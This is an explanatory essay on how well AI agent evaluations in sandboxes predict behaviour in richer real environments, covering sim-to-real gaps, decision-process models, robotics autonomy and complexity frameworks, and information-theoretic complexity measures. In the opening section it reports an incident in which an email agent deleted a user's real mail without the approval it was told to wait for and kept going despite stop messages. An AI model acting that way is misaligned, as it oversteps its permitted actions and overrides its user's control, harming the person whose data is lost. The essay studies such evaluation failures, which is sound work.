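# Do Agent Evaluations Still Predict Behavior as Environments Grow More Complex?

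## What does it mean for a test result to transfer?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting over several steps and observing the result of each. Most current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Developers test agents in simplified settings, such as a copy of office software filled with invented mail, or a service desk where a second language model plays the customer. People then use the same agents with real mail and real customers. The simplified setting is the test environment, and the more complex one is the target environment. Transfer is how well a result in the test environment predicts the result in the target environment.

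Robotics researchers faced this problem long before language model researchers did. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of walking robots that learn in a simulator and then often fail on real ground. (RL is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward.) Transfer may weaken steadily as the target environment becomes larger, changes more, hides more information and includes more actors. This is a hypothesis, and nobody can test it without first defining what counts as a result transferring.

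### Two mailboxes

Suppose a developer is building an office assistant that sorts mail, answers routine requests and keeps a calendar. Mistakes on a live account could do real harm, so the first trials happen in a sandbox, a closed copy of the software filled with mock data. *WorkBench* (2024), an early office test, has a mailbox of 500 emails and a calendar of 300 events, far fewer than many real accounts hold. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) adds simulated colleagues whom the agent can message, inside an invented software startup that evaluators can reset between runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customers by having a language model play a shopper or an airline passenger. The model is given a written identity, a wish and sometimes a mood, all hidden from the agent.

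Sandboxes have grown since then. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months at a company, with mail, chat, calendars, files and business systems. The agent has to work out from an employee's messages which tasks that employee is responsible for. Chen and colleagues tested 17 language models on the same 120 tasks, using the same scaffold for each, and scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1.

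Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes what happened when Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Yue had tried it in a test inbox for weeks without trouble, then had it work on the real inbox, telling it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for approval. It began deleting mail and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, the step in which a scaffold shortens its record of past steps to fit the model's limited input, and the instruction to wait was lost. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an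 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

This is one incident, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, and the diagnosis is the owner's own. If that diagnosis is right, weeks of success in the test inbox had probably never exercised the part that failed.

### An environment as a decision process

At any moment the mailbox is in some state, which includes every message, folder and appointment, and things no server stores, such as what a colleague meant by "soon". The agent takes an action, such as opening a message, searching, sending or deleting. The state then changes, partly by fixed rule and partly by chance, and some measure assigns a value to what happened.

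This is a Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

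An agent seldom sees the whole state, though. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a large office building where many corridors look alike. For such cases they add Ω, a set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, and to act well in one, an agent mainly needs memory. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. An ideal agent keeps a probability for each state it might be in and updates these probabilities after every step. A language-model agent usually keeps a cruder record, a running text of what it has seen and done, so a single missing line can matter as much as it did to Yue.

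The customer-service tests fit this description. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits the state of τ-bench into a database part and a user part. Database tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same records has the same effect, while the simulated customer's next reply is sampled randomly from a language model. The reward is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. *τ²-Bench* (2025) also gives the customer tools, for instance to change phone settings, so the next state depends on the actions of both agent and user. A real mailbox is closer to τ²-Bench, but with many more parties acting on the same records.

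### The gap between two scores

Call the test environment M_s and the target environment M_r, each a decision process of its own. The agent's policy, π, is whatever turns its observations so far into its next action; for the office assistant that means model and scaffold together. Let ψ be a score, such as the share of tasks done correctly. The sim-to-real gap, in the form that Da and colleagues use and that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry over to language-model agents, is

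G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π).

A positive gap means that the test result overstates how well the agent performs. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to mismatches in observation, action, transition or reward. The office example has one such mismatch. Chen and colleagues authorize every change in their simulated workspace in advance, so an agent never has to wait for consent there, but Yue needed the agent to wait.

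The definition requires ψ to be the same measure in simulation and in reality, which is easy to overlook. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. Both are reasonable scores for the same agent in the same sandbox, but comparing the first in simulation with the second in reality would produce a 36-point gap even if the environment were identical. Using the same measure is also difficult in practice, because a sandbox grader works from a hidden list of correct outcomes and a real mailbox has no such list. Somebody has to write one or judge both settings by hand.

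Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, met the condition by replacing the simulated customers with 451 people while keeping the agent, the 165 τ-bench tasks and the automatic grader the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, a gap of up to 14.2 points. The people were role-playing from written instructions, so the test was closer to real use but still some way from it.

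Gaps can also be negative. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) sorted retail tasks by how often an agent solved them with a simulated customer. On tasks it never solved in five simulated runs, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks it solved 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. So G was about −31 points on the hardest tasks and +21 on the moderate ones. Selection may explain some of the negative gap, since five failures in a row can be bad luck. Gaps of opposite sign partly cancel in an average, so a small overall gap can hide large ones.

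### Level, rank, trend and kinds of failure

A test can still be useful despite a large gap, because four things may carry over from test to target: the level of a score, the ranking of several agents, the trend across successive versions, and the kinds of failure that occur. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we run four office assistants in a sandbox and then in a real mailbox.

| Agent | Sandbox | Target | Gap (points) | Target, with A and D swapped |
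|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 40 | 35% |
| B | 80% | 45% | 35 | 45% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 30 | 40% |
| D | 60% | 35% | 25 | 50% |

Level transfer fails badly in the "Target" column. A company that bought agent A expecting it to complete nine tasks in ten gets five. Rank transfer is perfect, because the order A, B, C, D is unchanged. Each target score also happens to be half the sandbox score plus 5 points, so someone who knew this formula could recover the levels. Subtracting a fixed amount from every sandbox score would not work, because the gap ranges from 25 to 40 points.

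If the target scores of A and D are swapped, five of the six pairs of agents change order, and a company that picks the sandbox winner gets the worst of the four. The average gap is 32.5 points in both versions, so no one can tell from it alone whether the ranking holds. An observed swap can also be noise. A's lead over B shrinks from 10 points in the sandbox to 5 in the original target column, and with 100 independent runs per agent, the standard error of that 5-point lead is about 7 points. Each agent would need about 800 runs for the lead to be twice its standard error.

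Some evidence suggests that agents' ranks generally hold up better than their scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results on a subset of tasks to predict results on the full test for eight agent benchmarks, including cases where the agents being predicted had new scaffolds or arrived later. The predicted and actual rankings agreed closely throughout, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement). However, the share of variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 90% to 54% in the hardest condition. Each prediction stayed within a single benchmark and none involved a richer environment, so the result makes it more plausible that ranks transfer to a real mailbox but does not establish it.

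To see whether a trend transfers, we can read the original table from the bottom up, as four yearly releases of one product. The sandbox score rises 30 points and the target score rises 15, so the target score also improves, but half as fast. The trend could transfer less well than this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a narrow, recurring failure can limit an agent's real use even while its benchmark scores rise. Their example is web agents that get stuck on pop-ups and on the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

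Kinds of failure get less attention than scores, even though a developer can act on them without knowing any rate. Chen and colleagues found that weaker models failed mostly because they never noticed tasks (Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 60 of the 120 per run), while the strongest models noticed the tasks but did them wrong, most often in the business systems. If that pattern holds in real offices, developers could use it to decide where to put effort. It may not, since Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated customers brought out different failures than human customers did. A pass rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent may fail by making a small syntax error or by deleting an entire branch of a project, and both count as one failed task.

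### Two ways for a score to mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces it to work by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the conditions that produced it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes the concern as whether findings hold outside artificial laboratory conditions.

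A mailbox test that counted deleted messages as good sorting would lack construct validity even in its own sandbox. A test that did measure sorting could still lack external validity, because its results might not hold for an inbox a hundred times the size. In practice, the two problems are hard to separate. Zhou and colleagues found that when τ-bench's grader marked a conversation with a human customer as a failure, the customer judged it successful 70.6% of the time. With a measure like that, a stable score across two environments would not show that good service had carried over.

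Evidence on either point is often missing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity and only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

### Choosing a model and clearing it for use

Rank transfer is enough for a company that has decided to use an office assistant and only needs to choose which one. In the original table, the company picks A, which is the right choice even though the sandbox overstated A's score by 40 points. Deciding whether to use an assistant at all is harder. An assistant that completes half its tasks may take more work to check than it saves, so the company needs the level of the score to transfer.

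Safety decisions nearly always require knowing the level of a behavior, usually a rare one. Suppose agent A wrongly wipes a folder in 1 of 10,000 sandbox sessions and agent B in 1 of 1,000, while in real mailboxes the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The ranking and the ratio between the agents have transferred, but both rates are 100 times higher. A firm that runs 5,000 sessions a day with agent A would expect one wiped folder every two days from the sandbox rate, but would average 50 a day.

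Rare events are also hard to measure even inside the test environment. If an agent wipes nothing in 300 independent sandbox runs, the result rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A safety test can still be informative when it finds a failure, because a few confirmed incidents show that the agent is capable of the behavior, which Kirgis and colleagues accept as sufficient for some safety analyses. A clean result is much weaker evidence. According to Yue, the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so more runs there, no matter how many, would have missed that failure, and finding it beforehand would have required a larger inbox.

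## How did robotics measure environment complexity?

A developer who wants a harder test inbox needs a way to measure how much harder one inbox is than another. Builders of military and rescue robots had the same problem with terrain, weather and traffic. In July 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted people from more than 20 government organizations who worked on unmanned systems. These are machines, such as drones and driverless trucks, that act on the physical world with no operator aboard. The group had held 17 workshops by August 2007, and it developed a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS).

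*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) rates the environment separately from the task and from the amount of human help. Comparing a test environment with a target environment requires this separation. However, the framework is an unfinished draft, and several of its scales have no numbers.

### Why independence from humans is not enough

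Huang and colleagues describe a system's contextual autonomous capability along three axes, which are the missions it can perform (mission complexity), the environments in which it can perform them (environmental complexity), and how far it can do so without human help (human independence). They argue that a level of human independence means little without its context, and use a washing machine as an example. A washing machine runs a whole cycle without help, so if autonomy meant only working without people, it would rank above a robot that searches a collapsed building with occasional guidance from an operator.

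Each axis has its own metrics. Mission complexity depends on how many subtasks a mission breaks down into, how many vehicles must cooperate, how much planning has to happen during the mission, and how far ahead the system must understand its situation. The metrics for human independence include the share of mission time in which an operator intervenes, the share of the plan that people make in advance, and the operator's workload. They also include the kind of order a person gives, since assigning a whole mission leaves more to the machine than setting a route does. The environmental metrics cover the choices open to the robot, how fast its surroundings change, and how much of them it can perceive.

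Huang and colleagues also sketch reference descriptions for five points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | Mission | Environment | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static, simple | Remote control |
| 1 | Tasks for one subsystem | Static, simple, low risk | Decides and sets waypoints; interacts 66–95% of the time |
| 4 | Tasks for one vehicle | Changing but simple | Approves decisions; interacts 36–65% of the time |
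| 7 | Missions for a team | Fast-changing, complex, adversarial | Sets strategic goals; interacts 6–35% of the time |
| 10 | Missions for a team of teams | Least margin for error, most change and uncertainty | Almost no interaction |

A washing machine would score high in the last column and close to 0 in the other two.

### From metric scores to an axis score

To rate a system, evaluators break its mission into subtasks until each is simple enough to score. They score every subtask on every metric, combine the scores using weights, and then combine the subtasks in the same way until they reach the whole mission. In one example, part of a scouting mission is to move to a standoff position. This subtask scores 6 on one mission metric, with weight 1, and 8 on another, with weight 1.2. Huang and colleagues calculate

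(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

This formula divides by the number of metrics, whereas an ordinary weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and gives 7.1. As a result, a subtask that scores 10 on both metrics gets an 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number. They also say that evaluators should only use weights of 0 and 1 until guidelines exist, but their own example doesn't follow this rule.

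An average can also hide a weakness. A vehicle with poor perception can't carry out complex tactics however well it plans them, so Huang and colleagues suggest taking the lower of the two scores in such cases. Adding up the axes causes the same problem. Huang and colleagues consider three systems whose scores for mission, environment and human independence are (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6), which all add up to 15. If a job requires a 5 on every axis, the third system falls 3 points short on environment, but the total doesn't show this. Most of the working group thought a single number oversimplified autonomy, and the same objection applies to an agent benchmark that reports one score for everything.

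### Counting possible and correct moves

The central idea on the environmental axis is the solution ratio, which is the number of choices a robot could make divided by the number that would serve its task:

solution ratio = possible choices / correct choices.

In the middle of a large, flat, open field, every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If no available move is acceptable, the ratio is infinite. If the robot cannot move at all, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

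The calculation also works for software. Suppose the office assistant needs information to answer a customer. In the test inbox it can take 40 actions, 8 of which would help, so the solution ratio is 40/8 = 5. In the real account it can take 4,000 actions, and still only 8 would help, so the ratio is 500. An agent picking at random would choose a helpful action one time in 5 in the test and one time in 500 in the real account. The ratio therefore describes how hard a choice is for an agent that knows nothing about its options.

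Real agents usually know something. Suppose the 3,960 extra actions in the real account each open a file in a folder labeled "holiday photos". An agent that reads the label can rule out all of them at once, leaving the same 40 options as before. The ratio is still 500, although the choice has hardly become harder. (The files might still do harm if the scaffold copied them all into the agent's record and so triggered compaction.)

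The ratio can also be too low. On a narrow bridge, a robot may have only one way to go, the correct one, so the ratio is 1, the same as in the open field. But crossing a bridge barely wider than the robot takes far more precision. Huang and colleagues make the same point about a railway and a tunnel through rubble, which also have a ratio of 1. They therefore add a separate five-step difficulty scale, from open ground to a passage the machine can't fit through. A bridge 5% wider than the robot counts as "highly restrictive", one step below impossible.

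Office work can also leave only one sensible next step, such as entering an eight-digit account number for a payment. The solution ratio for that step is 1 if filling in the form counts as one action, but 1 in 100 million if entering each possible number counts as a separate action. Because the task is the same either way, a solution ratio means little unless the evaluator also states how finely they divided the actions.

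It is also unclear how to score a task with more than one step. Huang and colleagues say that the score for a whole mission should be "cumulative" over the separate ratios but do not give a formula. For ten steps with a ratio of 5 each, the sum is 50 and the product is almost 9.8 million. The product is the natural choice if the agent must get every step right and can't go back, because an agent choosing at random would then succeed about once in 9.8 million attempts. If the agent can undo mistakes, the product greatly exaggerates the difficulty.

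### Change, visibility and terrain

The solution ratio describes a single moment, so Huang and colleagues add variability, which covers how fast conditions change, by how much, and in what pattern. Road traffic often follows a pattern that a system can learn to predict, while combat may change at random. Some changes come from the robot itself, as when a vehicle raises dust that blocks its view of the road. The office assistant can also change its own environment, for example by sending colleagues ten questions and getting ten replies to handle. The framework rates the speed of change only as none, slow, medium or fast, with no numbers to separate them.

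Observability is whether the system can recognize and distinguish the things that matter. The proposed measure is how many features the system recognizes and how accurately. This corresponds to the observation probabilities in Kaelbling and colleagues' decision process. But the measure depends on the sensors as much as the surroundings. In the same fog, a robot with radar would recognize more features than one with only a camera, so its environment would appear easier.

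Before settling on these general metrics, the working group had tried to list everything in an environment that could matter. Its table has nine categories: static surroundings, dynamic surroundings, electromagnetic conditions, mobility, mapping and navigation, urban features, rural features, weather, and operational conditions such as enemy fire. Evaluators would record specific factors within each category. Obstacle density, for instance, is the number of obstacles in a square 1,000 meters on a side, in bands from fewer than 10 up to 1,000. Obstacle frequency ranges from less than one every five minutes to as many as ten per second.

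Such a list is easier to produce than a solution ratio, but adding up its entries can be misleading because the factors interact. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a light vehicle may cross clay easily, but hard rain makes even simple maneuvers almost impossible. Adding a score for soil to a score for weather would miss this interaction. Huang and colleagues had no formulas for combining the factors.

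### Problems the working group left open

Huang and colleagues acknowledge unsolved problems, the most serious of which may be the overlap between mission and environment. A choice is only correct relative to some task, so the solution ratio changes with the task even when the environment stays the same. For example, suppose a mailbox holds 400 messages, 200 of which contain invoices. The ratio is 2 if the assistant has to open any invoice, but 400 if it has to open a particular one. The working group considered merging the two axes but kept them separate because most participants found three axes clearer.

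Complexity also depends on the robot. A large vehicle can cross a ditch that stops a small one but can't fit on a narrow bridge that the small one can cross, so neither environment is harder for every robot. The group first called this axis "environmental difficulty" and renamed it because difficulty seemed too subjective, but the new name did not remove the dependence on the robot. Similarly, in software, a mailbox with 50,000 messages is much harder to work with for an agent that must page through the list than for one with a good search tool.

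The missing scales and weights are a more practical obstacle. The framework lists the scale for the solution ratio as "to be defined", and it had no guidelines yet for choosing the size of the area to be searched. Huang and colleagues also left for later how much a small change in the inputs would shift the final score. Two careful teams could therefore follow the framework's rules and still rate the same environment differently.

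These problems are much smaller when an evaluator only wants to compare two versions of one environment. The evaluator can keep the robot and the task fixed and change one feature at a time. Huang and colleagues propose simulators in which users adjust the road surface, hill slope or traffic density, and NIST was already building test arenas for rescue robots with adjustable difficulty. A developer could do the same with the office assistant by running identical requests in inboxes of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 messages. This would show how the agent's success changes with inbox size, though it would not produce a universal complexity score.

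### Risk as a shortfall in capability

Huang and colleagues also connect complexity to safety. They postulate, without data, that a mission's risk grows with the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the system has, on any or all of the axes. Under this postulate, risk falls once the system meets the requirements, though some may remain.

An evaluator knows only the capability that the agent has demonstrated. Suppose the office assistant has passed tests in an environment rated 3, and the real account is rated 7. The gap between required and demonstrated capability is 4 points. Nobody has tested the agent in an environment rated 7, so it may be more capable than its results show, but the gap is still a reason for caution.

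It is less clear whether risk grows in proportion to the gap. Proportionality only makes sense if the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7, which isn't guaranteed when the framework's users define many of the levels themselves. Risk may also jump at a threshold, such as the inbox size that triggers compaction.

### Operational design domains in driving

The working group later became a subcommittee of SAE, the engineering society behind the best-known levels of driving automation, according to NIST's entry for Huang (2004), *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*. SAE took a different approach to the environment for driving. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels by the roles of the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. At Level 3 the car drives itself under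 certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 it needs no human intervention under its specified conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none under any conditions.

A shuttle that circles a quiet campus and a taxi that crosses a busy city can both be Level 4. They differ in their operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system may run. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), these include limits on geography, surroundings and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The industry group AVSC has published a list of defined variables that manufacturers can use to describe these conditions.

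Regulators now rely on the concept. A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft required manufacturers to describe the conditions they had designed the system for: geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

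An operational design domain describes the environment by setting a boundary. It specifies whether a road is inside or outside, but not how much harder one permitted road is than another, so nobody has to decide how to weight rain against traffic. Testers still have a lot to do, because the boundary contains endless possible situations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* calls for tests to cover at least all essential scenarios in the original design.

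Some researchers want to apply the same idea to AI systems in general. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) compares it to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements. The paper argues that general-purpose models have so many uses that their risks can't be assessed as a whole. It calls for a new taxonomy of conditions because existing taxonomies cover conditions such as roads and weather.

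*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies a domain to agents that run on language models. In its hospital example, a crowded corridor is outside the domain during the hours when hospital policy forbids the robot to use it, even if the robot is physically able to. A dim corridor is inside the domain as long as the robot stays below a set speed. Outside the domain, no safety guarantees hold, however capable the robot is, and the system must fall back to a safe state or hand over to a person.

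For the office assistant, a domain might specify one user, at most 5,000 messages and no permission to delete. Yue's real inbox would have been outside any domain limited to the size of the test inbox. That would have been a useful warning, but only if someone had thought to include size among the conditions.

### Autonomy scales for AI agents

Most recent scales for AI agents are closer to SAE's levels than to ALFUS. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels are named after the user's role. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, a consultant gives advice when the agent asks, an approver signs off on important actions, and an observer can only watch or switch the agent off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses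 the same levels to rate the risk of agents that companies build for their own use. It traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

This scale measures only the human's role because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from both capability and environment. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy, like the washing machine.

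For enforcement, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. They also propose a test in which the agent first works alone and then receives more and more help until it reaches a required success rate. An assistant might reach that rate alone in a small inbox but need a person's approval to reach it in a large one. It would then get a different level in each, so a result from this test means little without a description of the test environment.

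*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels into a scale from no autonomy to full autonomy, which again measures how much the agent depends on a person. It adds a second scale, efficacy, which depends partly on whether the environment is simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. An agent with limited powers in a physical environment gets the same rating, E.3, as one with near-total control of a simulation. The rating reflects how much is at stake rather than how hard it is to act well. A robot in an empty field, where the solution ratio is 1, would outrank an equally powerful agent in an intricate simulated company.

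*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes ten axes and gives formulas for them. The autonomy score is based on how many actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a cap, averaged over tasks. Long stretches of easy, unsupervised work therefore raise the score as much as long stretches of hard work. The environment is covered by a separate axis for tool use, which counts successes after testers have altered interfaces or data formats. This axis doesn't measure the environment's size or how much information is hidden. The scale improves on ALFUS by combining its axes with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven profiles. With equal weights, the ALFUS scores (7, 2, 6) would give about 4.4, compared with 5 for (5, 5, 5).

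*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) separates autonomy from environmental interaction in its survey of agent metrics, but it uses "interaction" to mean the agent's ability to perceive and change its surroundings. One navigation metric in the survey scores a successful robot by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the path the robot took. A robot that walks 20 meters when the shortest path is 10 scores 0.5, the same as one that walks 2,000 meters when the shortest path is 1,000. The metric cancels out the size of the environment, which makes scores easier to compare but removes information that someone studying transfer would want.

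*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, provides the closest match to the ALFUS axes. It divides what it calls agenticness into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independence from human supervision. An environment counts as more complex if it spans several domains, involves several parties, requires work over a long time or calls for many tools. For example, a system that plays any board game expertly handles more environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. The paper provides no scale or formula, so an evaluator could use its list to describe how a test inbox differs from a real one, but not to measure the size of the difference.

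## How can the complexity of a software agent's environment be measured?

A mailbox is easier to measure than terrain because an evaluator can count its messages, copy it exactly and run the same request in it many times. Even so, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have well-established ways to check whether a simulated environment works correctly, but have done much less work on how to evaluate its complexity or how closely it matches the real one.

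The available measures come from information theory, research on AI systems in open-ended settings, counts of features such as tools and steps, and human ratings. All of them have the same problems that Huang and colleagues had with robots, because complexity depends partly on the task and partly on the agent. The time a person needs for the task has the best record of any measure at predicting agents' failures, but it barely describes the environment.

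### The shortest program and the simplest policy

In information theory, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A mailbox with 500 copies of one newsletter has low complexity, because a short program can print the same text 500 times. If the mailbox has 500 different letters instead, the program has to contain nearly all of their text in compressed form, so the complexity is higher.

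The C-test, an intelligence test in which people continue a series of letters, uses a version of this measure that also counts computing time. The series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9 (the answer is m), while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a difficulty of 14 (the answer is d). People's success correlated with these difficulties and with their IQ test results, according to *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014).

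In a letter-series puzzle, the rule that produces the letters is also the solution, so the puzzle and its solution are equally complex. Hernández-Orallo points out that this is not true when an agent acts in an environment. The environment's complexity is then only a rough upper limit on the complexity of an acceptable policy, meaning one that reaches some chosen score. A policy could contain a full description of the environment and calculate what to do from that, so an acceptable policy seldom needs to be much longer than the description and can be far shorter.

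Suppose a real inbox has 50,000 messages that compress to 25 megabytes, and the office assistant has to archive everything older than a year. One line of code can do this. Another 50,000 messages would roughly double the length of the environment's description without changing the policy. Now suppose the assistant has to search the same inbox to find out whether anyone has promised a particular customer a refund. The messages are the same, but the policy has to be much longer because people can promise a refund in many different ways.

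Hernández-Orallo therefore looks for difficulty in the policies. In the simplest version, the difficulty of a task μ is

difficulty(μ) = min L(π), over all policies π that reach the required score on μ,

where L(π) is the length of the policy in bits. A fuller version adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of computing steps, which penalizes short policies that work by brute force. A program that tries every eight-digit account number is only a few lines long, for example, but its 100 million attempts would add about 27 bits, even at one step per attempt.

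*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) considers the whole population of policies and counts an environment as easy if many simple policies do well in it. Hernández-Orallo tried this with very simple agents in tiny artificial worlds made of rows of cells that change by fixed rules. The paper also criticizes the common practice of measuring difficulty by maze size or number of states, because such measures are informal and usually specific to one domain.

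Policy length is hard to use in practice. No general method can find the shortest program in every case, so researchers have to estimate its length by compression or by searching through small policies. The length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a 25-megabyte mailbox but can exceed the whole length of a one-line policy. The problem is worse with language models, because a policy like "Refund duplicate payments" can be three words long only if the model's training has already covered what a refund is.

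The evidence that description length predicts failure comes mainly from tests in which people continued letter series. For artificial agents, Hernández-Orallo describes an earlier attempt to grade machine intelligence tests by the complexity of the environment's rules, and judges that it did not capture difficulty well. Both papers are older than language-model agents, so neither tests whether policy length predicts how those agents fail.

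### Complexity with and without the agent

*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) divides complexity into intrinsic and extrinsic parts. Intrinsic complexity exists whether or not the agent acts. It covers both the environment, including its objects, rules and other actors, and the set of possible solutions to the task. Extrinsic complexity depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills; for example, a rock in the path matters for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a bulldozer.

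Even within the intrinsic part, the complexity of an environment can differ widely from the complexity of its solutions. A city street contains thousands more kinds of object than a chessboard, but if the task is to move a car forward one meter, the street is the easier problem. One can also increase while the other decreases. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, but if the boulder blocks a wrong turn, the maze becomes easier to solve.

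Doctor and colleagues propose three kinds of measure. Dimensionality is the size of the problem. For games, they take the base-10 logarithm of the number of possible states, or of the number of ways a game could go, log₁₀(bᵈ), where b is the number of moves available at each turn and d is the length of an average game. In one of their examples, an agent in a version of Minecraft has to craft a pogo stick. With 43 possible actions and about 500 steps, the result is log₁₀(43⁵⁰⁰), or about 817. (Tic-tac-toe scores 5.)

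Sparsity, the share of possible action sequences that succeed, extends the solution ratio from robotics to a whole task. Doctor and colleagues calculate it for an agent that stands 12 moves from a tree and has to collect wood in 13 actions. Of the 43¹³ possible sequences, 792 succeed, a share of about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Like the solution ratio, sparsity gives the chance of success for an agent that acts at random, whereas an agent that can see the tree and walk toward it will succeed.

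The main measure of diversity, the third kind of complexity, is Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each kind of thing or event. Entropy is zero when only one thing can happen and highest when everything is equally likely. The result depends on how the evaluator divides the world into kinds, and Doctor and colleagues admit that their description of the pogo-stick task is subjective.

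They also report a case in which the measures did not reflect a large change in difficulty. In CartPole, a standard exercise for learning systems, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Raising gravity from 9.8 to 250 meters per second squared cut one type of learning agent's performance by about half. But the states and moves stayed the same, and the share of successful sequences fell only from 0.117 to 0.112. The entropy of the agent's observations fell from 20.6 to 17.6, which if anything suggests a simpler environment.

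A measure based on agents did detect the change. Following a proposal by Pereyda and Holder, Doctor and colleagues looked for the neural network with the fewest layers that could keep the pole up for a given time. Higher gravity required more layers. This measure is similar to Hernández-Orallo's shortest policy and is practical to compute, but it requires training many agents, which already shows the evaluator how they perform.

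The framework has been more useful for explaining failures after they happen. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater robot whose planning software came from a simulator where every change in the sensor readings reflected a real change in the world. In the ocean, noise changed the readings constantly, and the robot could get stuck replanning. Its developers fixed this by grouping similar readings. In the framework's terms, the ocean had higher dimensionality and diversity than the simulator. But Doctor and colleagues leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder, or only harder on average.

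### Counting tools, steps and text

Most builders of agent benchmarks measure an environment's complexity by counting its parts, such as tools. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, has 42 sandboxes with 3 to 29 tools each. Every tool is deterministic, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The paper contrasts this with real deployments, where an agent may face hundreds of functions across dozens of systems, partial failures, and other users changing the data during a task.

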